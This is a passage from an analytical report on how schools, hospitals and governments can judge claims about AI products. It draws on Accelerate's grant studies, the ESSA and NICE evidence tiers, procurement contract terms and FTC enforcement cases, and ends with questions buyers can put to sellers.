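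| Schools | Often the company | Whoever ran the studies submitted |
| Evaluator | Accelerate | The Chartered College of Teaching, a professional body |
| Outcome and comparison | Researchers, with the company's input | Whoever ran the studies submitted |
| Data | Company and district, which share them with the researchers | Mostly the company |
| Money | Accelerate | The government |
| Publication | Accelerate | The company decides which studies to submit |

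### Accelerate's ten products

Accelerate gave ten organisations grants of $150,000 to $200,000 each to run their tools in schools, and paired each with outside researchers. The tools included virtual reality for language learning, a maths tutor that pupils talk to, and software that comments on their writing. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) reports that the studies followed about 21,000 students in fourteen states. They were quasi-experiments, though Jennifer Bronson, a manager at Accelerate, wrote in July that only nine of the ten had comparison groups.

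In September 2026, Accelerate promised to publish a summary of every study, "whether the findings are encouraging, disappointing, or inconclusive". It had named the ten recipients at the start, so if only six results have appeared by the end of 2027, readers can tell that four are missing. But it made the promise after the school year had ended, when it may already have seen some results. The following year's grants require that recipients be named publicly "regardless of results", according to Granted AI, a website that reprints grant notices.

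By early December 2026, at least two results were out, and both were favourable. Two are too few to judge the programme by, and favourable results may be quicker to write up. EDSI, the University of Maryland centre that studied two of the ten products, expects to release findings into early 2027.

One of the two was the 0.11 SD result for Goblins, the maths website in Arizona. Half the pupils reached the target of two problems a week, which is unusually good for educational software. But Barshay notes that only 6% used it for half an hour a week, a more common target. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomised trial to test whether Goblins caused the gain.

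Usage was low elsewhere too. In *What a Year of Generative AI in Real Classrooms Is Teaching Us*, Bronson (2026) describes a literacy tool that only 28% of eligible students used in one North Carolina district, compared with 52% in a Georgia district. If the tool raised its users' scores by 0.20 SD, the average gain across the North Carolina district would be less than 0.06 SD. Even an independent study can therefore give a district the wrong figure for its budget if it compares users with non-users.

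### LitLab's large effect

LitLab's result is more striking and harder to believe. Children read stories aloud to the software, which scores their accuracy and speed and shows the teacher the results. Accelerate's *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* (2026) reports a study of children from kindergarten to second grade in nine Arkansas schools. Eighteen teachers volunteered to use LitLab for just under 14 weeks. The research firm SETA-ED matched their pupils with similar children in other classrooms and compared 410 children on the state's spring literacy test. The LitLab group scored 0.38 SD higher, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.60.

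That effect is more than twice the average of about 0.16 SD in studies of reading technology, although the children used LitLab for only about half the planned time. The median child used it for 255 minutes in total. The researchers themselves wrote that the result "warrants scrutiny before it warrants confidence".

Teachers who volunteer may already give more reading practice than their colleagues, and the researchers had no data on teachers to adjust for this. They also knew little about where the children started, because the autumn reading check rated each child only as "ready" or "at risk". Suppose the "ready" children in the LitLab group were at the 70th percentile on average and their matches at the 60th. The matching would miss this gap of about 0.27 SD. If 70% of the gap lasted until spring, it would produce a difference of 0.19 SD, half of the reported effect, even if LitLab did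 nothing.

The researchers registered their plan before they saw any results, but they changed the main outcome from scores on particular reading skills to the overall score. They had a sensible reason, which was that the skills differ by grade and the overall score let them combine the grades. They also disclosed the switch, unlike most of the antidepressant articles that swapped outcomes. On the skill scores, all nine estimates favoured LitLab, but none was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. They left out 80 LitLab users who had no close match, mostly white second-graders, so the result may not apply to children like them.

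The earlier method for discounting Google's trial also works here. Suppose a reader expected an effect of 0.16 SD, give or take 0.15, before seeing the result, and thinks these problems added 0.15 SD, give or take 0.10. The best estimate is then about 0.19 SD, half the headline figure. The expected bias is three times what seemed reasonable for Google's trial in Sierra Leone, although Google was testing its own product and Accelerate had nothing to sell. SETA-ED's researchers could not randomly assign classes, as Google's did.

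Expressing effects as months of learning can mislead here, as years did in Google's announcements. Accelerate equates LitLab's effect of 0.38 standard deviations with two to three extra months of learning and Goblins' 0.11 with about three, because young children's reading improves far more in a year than older pupils' maths does. A school board that compared only the months would think the two products had similar effects.

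LitLab's difficulties also show why few companies get this far. According to the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Evidence, Rigor, and the Race to Market* (2026), the company struggled to find schools that would agree even to a 15-minute teacher survey. It eventually recruited some in a district where a few teachers already used the product. LitLab's head of learning, Drew McCann, acknowledged that random assignment would have been better but said it would have taken longer to arrange. Even without it, the company barely fitted in the lessons before the state test.

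### Who volunteers for a test?

Accelerate chose products that schools already used and whose makers agreed to a public evaluation. A company whose records show that pupils abandon its tutor after a week has little reason to apply. Even if all ten products work, we will learn little about the hundreds that nobody entered. The districts were also willing, as were the teachers and families in Arkansas, so one study can select for enthusiasm at several levels.

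The grants themselves may affect the results, because a company can spend $200,000 on the kind of extra help that the field monitors gave in Sierra Leone. Under the new round's terms, the researchers who evaluate a tool also give its maker regular feedback. This may well improve the product, but an evaluator who has spent a year advising a company could find it harder to conclude that the tool failed. (None of this means that Accelerate's findings are wrong, and a disappointing result from such favourable conditions would be especially informative.)

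### England's evidence board

England's EdTech Evidence Board reviewed evidence but did not run new trials. The Chartered College of Teaching's *EdTech Evidence Board Evaluation Criteria* (2026) explains that a small number of companies would submit portfolios of evidence, which a trained panel would judge against set criteria. The pilot ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The Education Policy Institute's *Edtech decision-making and inclusive practice* (2025) describes the board's job as evaluating research that the companies themselves produced.

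Lucas (2026), in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'fragmented and insufficient'*, reports that companies made many claims to the panel, but most were "impossible to substantiate". The evidence also often didn't match what schools needed. The products may still work despite the poor evidence. But these companies had agreed to let the panel examine their evidence, and there is little reason to expect better evidence from those that didn't take part.

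A review of this kind is probably much cheaper than a set of trials, and it can expose a claim that has no evidence. But the panel couldn't tell that a company had run a good study four times and submitted only one of the results unless it had a list of every study the company had started.

In October 2026, ministers announced a plan to certify educational technology to help schools choose safe tools (Kenney, 2026, *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*). A month later, Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reported that the education department would run the scheme itself, and that participation could become a legal requirement if too few companies joined. Compulsory participation would deal with the problem that only willing companies take part, which neither Accelerate nor the pilot solved. A certificate that a chatbot is safe for children would not show that they learn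 anything from it, but schools might easily assume it did. The department also promotes technology as part of its plans to modernise schools, so it has its own interest in the results.

New evidence should come from a separate national testbed, which the Department for Education is running with the Education Endowment Foundation. The foundation's *New partnership with the Department for Education to build the evidence base* says the programme may cover AI.

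### Paying from a common pot

Few buyers can pay for a trial on their own. Suppose the imaginary district with 4,000 pupils spends $25 per pupil on its AI tutor, or $100,000 a year. A $400,000 evaluation would cost as much as four years of the tutor. But fifty such districts would together spend $5 million a year, and the same evaluation would cost 8% of that. Each district would rather let the other 49 pay, so somebody has to collect the money from all of them.

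The market has not produced independent testing by itself. In 2015, a group linked to the University of Virginia started the Jefferson Education Accelerator to test educational products with university researchers. It raised $11 million, according to EdSurge's *Jeffersonian Meritocracy* (2015). Some of the venture's proceeds were to support the university's education school foundation, so the foundation had a stake in its success. The accelerator's head, Bart Epstein, later found that many people who bought products for schools weren't looking for proof that the products worked, according to LittleSis' *Program Jefferson Education Accelerator*. He moved on to a non-profit that aimed to help teachers make better choices.

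Two existing bodies fund evaluations in different ways. The Education Endowment Foundation began in 2011 with a £125 million government grant and pays for trials in English schools. It usually appoints an evaluator other than the programme's developer. But it takes some technology money, from Google.org, for a project to help teachers use evidence on technology and AI. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a philanthropically funded American body, reviews evidence on digital health products and assesses whether any benefit is worth the cost. In 2024 it concluded that most digital tools for managing diabetes did not improve patients' health enough to justify the extra spending.

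The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is the most interesting model for AI because it is partly funded by the industry whose products are in question. Car and engine makers pay about half of its core budget, and the US Environmental Protection Agency pays the rest. The two funders often want opposite answers, and neither picks the researchers. In the 1990s, industry critics attacked two studies that linked fine particles to early deaths. The institute gave the original data to a new team, whose reanalysis in 2000 broadly confirmed the results and was hard for either side to dismiss because both had helped fund it.

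AI companies could pay into a similar fund, perhaps through a small charge on each licence, with matching public money. But carmakers share an interest in a pollutant that all their engines produce, while a fund for AI tutors would have to decide whose product to test first, and rival companies would lobby over that decision. Choosing products by the number of pupils using them would reduce these disputes, and the fund wouldn't need companies to volunteer.

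### Getting access to a product that keeps changing

Anyone can buy a textbook and test it, but an AI tutor runs on its maker's computers, so researchers may need the company's permission, its usage records and a way to link those records to pupils' test scores. Under the new Accelerate terms, companies must share these records throughout the year. A licence for an AI tool could also bar customers from publishing test results without permission, as some database companies have long done with speed tests. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI licences contain such a clause.

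Researchers can sometimes test a product without much help from the company. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Khan Academy took no part in designing or running the trial. Randomly chosen students used Khan Academy's maths practice with the AI tutor in their existing remedial sessions. *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) reports that access to Khanmigo did not improve maths results beyond practice on Khan Academy alone.

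The company still chose which number to promote. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan wants to "anchor on" a gain of 0.14 SD. That figure comes from a secondary analysis of students who were behind, adjusted to show the implied effect of a full year of active participation. It may be a fair estimate for the practice programme, but it doesn't show that the AI tutor added anything.

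An AI product can also change a lot in two years. Stanford SCALE's *Research Study Repository* summarises a paper by Udeshi and colleagues (2026), who moved an AI tutor from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-4.1. The tutor then gave away final answers about 97% less often. If the old version taught pupils nothing and the new one would add 0.20 SD over a year, a trial that switched versions halfway through the year might find an effect of about 0.10 SD, which is wrong for both versions.

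Keeping the same model until the trial ends is the simplest answer, but pupils would then miss improvements, including safety fixes, and the school might end up with a careful estimate for a product it can no longer buy.

Short trials that researchers repeat with each new model avoid some of this. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, the American maths trial, found no overall gain from adding an AI tutor. More than 6,000 pupils took the follow-up test one week later. The researchers used a platform built for research, so they could in principle repeat the trial whenever the model changed. But a test after one week can't show what pupils remember at the end of the school year. A company that ran a short trial every month could also advertise only its best result, so someone else should publish all the results.

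Researchers can also test a way of using AI instead of a particular version. The same maths trial did this by varying whether pupils had to master a skill before moving on. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes a trial, running from February to May 2027, that will randomly assign college departments in England either to receive short guidance on Copilot or to carry on as usual, with any AI tools they like. The findings may still be useful after Copilot changes, because they concern the guidance. But the Behavioural Insights Team both wrote the guidance and is evaluating it, so the trial is independent of Microsoft but not of the guidance's developer. The trial also measures time using teachers' diaries, which may be unreliable, since the programmers METR studied thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them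 down.

A third party can also give researchers access to company data. Digital Promise's *New Grants Support Research into Math Education* (2026) announces grants of $18,000 to $165,000 for researchers to use records from Khan Academy, Curriculum Associates and others. This approach is cheap, and the records can cover many versions of a product. But the grants are for research on motivation, engagement and persistence, not on whether the products work. Usage records also can't replace a comparison group. They would be most useful alongside short trials, to show which model each pupil used and when it changed.

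### Is it too slow and too expensive?

Companies often object that independent testing takes years and costs more than a small firm can afford. The two-year Khanmigo trial supports the complaint about time, but most of the other trials are much shorter. LitLab's classroom phase took 14 weeks, and the Copilot trial will take about four months. In Accelerate's new round, companies applied in February 2026 and final reports are due in June 2027, 16 months later. A model could still go out of date in that time, but it is less than half the three-year wait in which the imaginary district's pupils would lose so much.

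Much of the delay occurs outside teaching and testing. LitLab's results came out more than seven months after the state test began, over twice as long as the children had used the product. Bronson says the hardest obstacles for Accelerate's researchers were data-sharing agreements, ethics approval and getting partners to cooperate. States could shorten these steps with standard agreements, whoever pays for the research.

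Independent testing costs a lot for a small company but little for a public programme. Accelerate's ten grants totalled $1.5 million to $2 million, or about $71 to $95 for each of the 21,000 students. These figures exclude the researchers' fees, which Accelerate pays separately, but include the cost of running the tools in schools, part of which a buyer would have to pay anyway.

But the cheapest and fastest study can be poor value. LitLab saved time by using volunteers, and a careful reader might halve the resulting estimate. In the new round, Accelerate offers $250,000 for the strongest study designs and $200,000 for quasi-experiments. One of the 11 organisations chosen, Eedi, has announced a randomised trial of its AI tutor.

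## What should a government or buyer require before acting on a claim?

Results from Accelerate's new round, which includes Eedi's trial, are not due until June 2027, and many districts will have to decide about an AI tutor before then. They will have to judge whether the maker's claim is likely enough to be true for what they plan to do. How likely it needs to be depends on what happens if they are wrong.

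A school that pays for one month of a useless quiz generator loses a few dollars. A hospital may lose a patient by relying on a poor sepsis alarm or by refusing a good one. Some mistakes are also harder to undo. A district can easily drop a monthly subscription, but not a five-year contract for which it has already dismissed its human tutors.

Using a product can produce evidence of whether it works, but usually only if some people go without it for a while. If a district gives every pupil an AI tutor and scores rise by 5 points, it can't tell whether the tutor, a new curriculum or an easier exam caused the rise.

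### Buy, refuse or run a pilot

The imaginary district has 4,000 pupils, and the tutor costs $25 per pupil a year. A gain of 10 points would just justify that price, so each point is worth $2.50 per pupil, or $10,000 a year across the district. After discounting the company's reported gain of 12 points, the district thinks the tutor is equally likely to add 14 points or 2. (Real uncertainty covers many values, but two keep the sums short.)

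If the district spends $100,000 to buy the tutor for everyone, it gets $140,000 of benefit a year if the tutor adds 14 points, but only $20,000 if it adds 2.

The district could instead randomly choose classes with 1,000 pupils in total, give them the tutor for a year, and compare their state test scores with those of the other 3,000. Licences would cost $25,000 and the analysis perhaps $15,000. The standard error of the measured gain would be about 3 points if the district chose pupils individually, but choosing whole classes makes it larger, say 4.7. The district would then buy the tutor for every pupil for the next two years only if the measured gain was above 8 points, halfway between the two possibilities. It would make the right choice about nine times in ten.

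| Net result over three years | Tutor adds 14 points | Tutor adds 2 points | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy for everyone now | +$120,000 | −$240,000 | −$60,000 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pilot, then decide | +$67,000 | −$51,000 | +$8,000 |

If the tutor is good, the pilot year brings $35,000 of benefit and costs $40,000, a loss of $5,000. The district then has a 90% chance of two good years worth $80,000 in total, so the expected value is −$5,000 + 0.9 × $80,000 = $67,000.

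With these figures, the district should refuse if it puts the chance of a 14-point gain below about 43%, buy at once if it puts the chance above about 78%, and run a pilot in between. The company therefore has a reason to produce better evidence, which could make the pilot unnecessary.

An average profit of $8,000 is small, and a more expensive analysis would eliminate it. But other districts could use the result too, and a similar district that waited for it could expect to gain about $28,000 over the next two years without paying for a pilot. The pilot also tests the tutor with the district's own teachers and at its usual level of use. The seller's stake hardly matters because the district holds the scores.

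A hospital can first test an AI system without affecting patients. NICE, which advises Britain's National Health Service (NHS), describes running a system in "silent mode" in its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018, last updated in 2022). The system processes the hospital's own data, but staff don't use its output to make decisions about care. A hospital that had run Epic's sepsis model this way could have counted the cases the model missed before relying on its alarm. A silent test can't show whether the system would help patients, so a hospital that likes the result still needs a comparison like the one the Cleveland emergency department ran.

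### What the official tiers accept

Buyers who can't run a pilot often look for an official grade of evidence. The Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), the main US law on federal support for schools, has four tiers of evidence. To reach any of the top three, a programme needs at least one study of the right type that found a statistically significant benefit.

| ESSA tier | Minimum evidence | How a maker's own study could qualify |
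|---|---|---|
| 1, strong | A well-run randomised trial | The company runs the trial and analyses it |
| 2, moderate | A well-run quasi-experiment | The company pays for a comparison of schools with and without the product |
| 3, promising | A correlational study with statistical controls for selection bias | The company compares heavy and light users and adjusts for earlier scores |
| 4, rationale | Research suggesting that the product is likely to work, plus continuing efforts to study it | The company cites research on similar products and starts a study |

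The law's definitions require only one success and don't mention who ran the study or paid for it. If a company ran five trials of a useless tutor, it would have about a 12% chance of finding at least one statistically significant benefit. With ten trials, the chance would be about 22%. The US Department of Education's rules add conditions on sample size and the number of sites, and they take account of overriding negative effects. But finding no significant effect doesn't count as a negative effect, so four trials with that result needn't cancel one success.

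The What Works Clearinghouse (2022), which assigns these tiers to studies it reviews, deals with part of the problem in its handbook. In subjects with plenty of independent tests, it now rates a single study only on tests that neither the developer nor the study's authors made. It also combines a study's main results on the same subject instead of taking the highest rating any of them earned, as it once did. A company therefore gains less by giving six reading tests and advertising the best. But these rules don't stop a company's employees from running the study.

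The clearinghouse also now accepts studies that test several measures together, because these give a valid estimate for the whole package. That is reasonable, but a district could see a good rating for a tutor that was tested with tablets, coaching and an extra weekly lesson, and then buy only the tutor.

A grade also depends on who awards it. *What Does 'Evidence-Based' Mean?* (Sparks, 2024) reports on a comparison of ten clearinghouses that had rated nearly 1,360 programmes. Most of the programmes (83%) had a rating from only one clearinghouse. Where a programme had several ratings, they were consistent less than a third of the time. Five clearinghouses had reviewed one peer-tutoring programme, and their verdicts ranged from recommending the whole programme to finding it unpromising in both maths and reading. A company is likely to quote the most favourable rating.

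NICE sorts digital products into three tiers by risk. Tier A covers systems that save staff time or money, tier B covers communication, health diaries and general advice, and tier C covers products that inform care, diagnose or treat. Only tier C products must meet the standard on evidence of effectiveness. Software that treats a condition needs at least one high-quality experiment or quasi-experiment in a setting relevant to Britain, and NICE prefers a randomised trial. For software that supports a diagnosis, a study of accuracy can count, though NICE warns that accuracy alone doesn't show that the software is useful in care.

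NICE's general advice on judging this evidence covers the study's setting, its timing, peer review and whether it tested the same product, but not who paid for the study. Products in all three tiers also need evidence that they deliver their benefits in practice, but that evidence can include a statement from a pilot site. A program that schedules hospital staff could therefore meet much of this standard with a letter from one satisfied hospital. The framework is also voluntary, so an NHS buyer may ignore it.

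It still makes sense to require less evidence for a scheduling program than for one that diagnoses strokes. But both systems set a minimum for the type of study and barely address the company's control over it, so a buyer who relies on a tier should still ask how many studies the company ran.

### Terms to put in the contract

A contract can shift some of the risk to the seller. Suppose the district offers the tutor's maker $15 per pupil, plus another $15 if pupils gain more than 10 points over a comparison group chosen by lot. If the gain is measured with the pilot's standard error of 4.7 points, the maker of a tutor that really adds 14 points has about an 80% chance of the bonus and can expect $27 per pupil. If the tutor adds only 2 points, the chance falls to about 4% and the expected payment to less than $16. A company that knows its tutor works should prefer this offer to the flat $25,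 unless it is too small to wait for the money. A large company's refusal would therefore be some evidence that it doubts its tutor works.

The evidence on payment by results in schools is old and discouraging. In 1970-71, the US Office of Economic Opportunity paid six companies in 18 districts according to how much their pupils gained in reading and maths. Edward Gramlich and Patricia Koshel, who evaluated the experiment for the Brookings Institution in 1975, found that these pupils did hardly better than comparison pupils. In an earlier contract in Texarkana, an evaluator found that the company had put test questions into its lessons. Payment by results may save a buyer from paying in full for a failure, but it doesn't make a weak product work. Someone other than the seller must also control the test.

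Other terms cost the seller less:

- The buyer gets records of who used the product and how much, in a form it can link to results.
- The seller gives notice before it changes the model, and the buyer may cancel if the new version does worse.
- The buyer and its researchers may publish what they find, good or bad.

NICE asks for something close to the first two. Under its framework, the company and buyer should agree on a plan for reporting how much people use the product. For AI products, they should also agree on how often the company will update the software, how it will detect falling performance and whom it will tell. The framework sets no penalty for a company that breaks the plan, so a contract should add one. Notice of changes is useful because a new model can behave quite differently under the same product name, as with the tutor that moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1.

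There seems to be no good study of whether such terms lead to better purchases. The case for them is that they cost little and that a district without them could pay for a pilot and then be unable to get the data or publish the result.

### Laws against unsupported claims

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US law on deceptive advertising, already requires companies to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before they advertise it (FTC, 1984). How much evidence they need depends partly on the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one and the cost of the research. A buyer should weigh much the same things. If a company advertises that "studies show" a benefit, it must have such studies.

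The rule also covers what an advertisement implies. The brochure for the imaginary tutor presented the software's exam score as "95% mastery of fourth-grade reading standards", so the tutor's maker could need evidence about pupils too.

The AI case closest to a school's concerns is that of Evolv, which sold AI scanners that it said could find weapons, ignore harmless items, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The scanners were in more than 800 American schools. According to the FTC, the scanners reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone later used to stab a student, and when officials raised the sensitivity, half the alarms were false.

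Evolv settled without admitting the allegations. A court order of 5 December 2024, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars it from making claims about its products' performance without "competent and reliable evidence". Qualified people, who may work for the company, must produce the evidence objectively. The evidence must also be sufficient in light of everything else known on the question. By that standard, one good trial and four failures would be a poor basis for a claim, though the same record might qualify for an ESSA tier.

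The order let some schools cancel their contracts, but not those that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they had been able to judge for themselves. Commissioner Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but objected to giving any school the right to cancel. A district that runs a pilot should therefore write a right to cancel into its contract rather than expect a regulator to supply one later.

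In another case, Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The National Law Review reports that in independent testing it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content, about as good as chance. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the model to classify only academic writing. The FTC's final order in August 2025 requires the company to keep evidence for its claims and report to the agency each year for four years.

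The FTC has since become less willing to restrict what AI products can do. In December 2025 it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, because it found that the order burdened innovation and that the alleged conduct broke no law. But that case concerned how people might use the tool, and the agency has kept pursuing false claims about what AI products achieve. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls this a "dual approach". In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over an AI marketing service that they allegedly claimed to offer but did not provide.

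Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen cases that the FTC began in 2025 over exaggerated AI claims. The same standard applies to claims made to businesses as to claims made to consumers. Fleischaker adds that the advertising industry's own watchdog has criticised productivity claims that rest on users' impressions. That description would fit the survey behind Microsoft's claim of five minutes saved per visit.

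These cases mostly involve products that allegedly did far less than the seller claimed. They don't suggest that the FTC would act over a choice between 0.258 and 0.380 SD from the same trial. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing. The FTC also normally asks companies for their evidence in private, so a district can't look it up. But a company must have the evidence before it advertises, so a district can fairly ask for it and expect an answer within days.

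Britain's advertising code similarly requires companies to hold documentary evidence for an objective claim before they publish it. The Advertising Standards Authority can tell a company to withdraw an advertisement, but it can't impose a fine.

State officials can act too. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces had advertised a rate of "severe hallucinations" (serious invented or misleading statements) below one per 100,000. At least four large Texas hospitals used the product. The attorney general's office alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied this and any wrongdoing, and paid no penalty.

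A hospital could have questioned the figure with a short calculation. If the rate is per summary, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe error to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work. Pieces may have used automatic checks or counted something other than summaries, so a buyer can't judge the figure without knowing how the company defined and measured it.

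The settlement requires Pieces to state clearly what its accuracy figures mean or have an outside auditor support them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces must also tell customers about known risks and disclose any payments to people who endorse the product. The terms last five years, so they should end in 2029. Two hospital groups had recently invested in Pieces, which is a reason to ask any hospital that recommends a product whether it owns part of the company.

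### What should governments require of every seller?

Governments could go further and require disclosure, registration or trials. Disclosure is cheapest, but the experiments with jars of coins give little reason to expect a statement of interests to protect buyers by itself. It would be more useful to make companies disclose facts buyers can act on, such as how many studies they have started and who held the data.

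Registering a study takes a few days of work at most, which even a small company can manage. Deciding what to register is harder, since a software company may run hundreds of small experiments a year inside its product. A sensible rule would require companies to register any study they intend to use in selling, and would treat the rest as exploratory. A government could do this without a new law by announcing that public buyers will give full credit only to registered studies, much as leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only registered trials.

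Registration also needs enforcement. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked more than 4,000 medical trials that US law required to report results on the public registry within a year. Only 41% met the deadline, and 36% had not reported at all. A similar rule for AI products would need someone to check for missing results and impose a penalty, such as a pause in public purchases.

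Compulsory trials would be much harder on small firms than on large ones. A $400,000 evaluation is 20% of a year's revenue for a company that sells its tutor to 20 districts at $100,000 each, but 0.4% for one with 1,000 such customers. If every seller had to finish a trial before its first sale, large companies would face less competition, even though their tutors might not be better. Districts would also find it harder to pilot new products.

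Public money is the better way to pay for trials, and governments should spend it first on products that many people already use, because mistakes about those do the most harm. A small company would then have to register its studies, answer buyers' questions and accept an evaluation once its product was widely used. Some poor products would reach a few thousand pupils before anyone tested them properly. That seems acceptable for a reading tutor that a school can drop after a term, but it would not be for software that decides which patients see a doctor first.

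### Questions for any benefit claim

A buyer can ask a company, a university or a campaign group these questions. The early ones take minutes and will be enough to reject many claims.

1. What improved: the software's score, users' opinions, the time a task took, or people's results?
2. Compared with what?
3. Did the study test the version on sale, with people like ours and no more help than we will get?
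4. What was the average gain among everyone who was given the product, and how uncertain is it?
5. Who chose the measure, held the data and could have stopped publication?
6. How many other studies of the product has anyone started, and what did they find?
7. After a discount for the answers so far, is the likely gain worth the full cost, including staff time?
8. What do we lose if we wrongly buy or wrongly refuse, and could we try the product on a randomly chosen group first?
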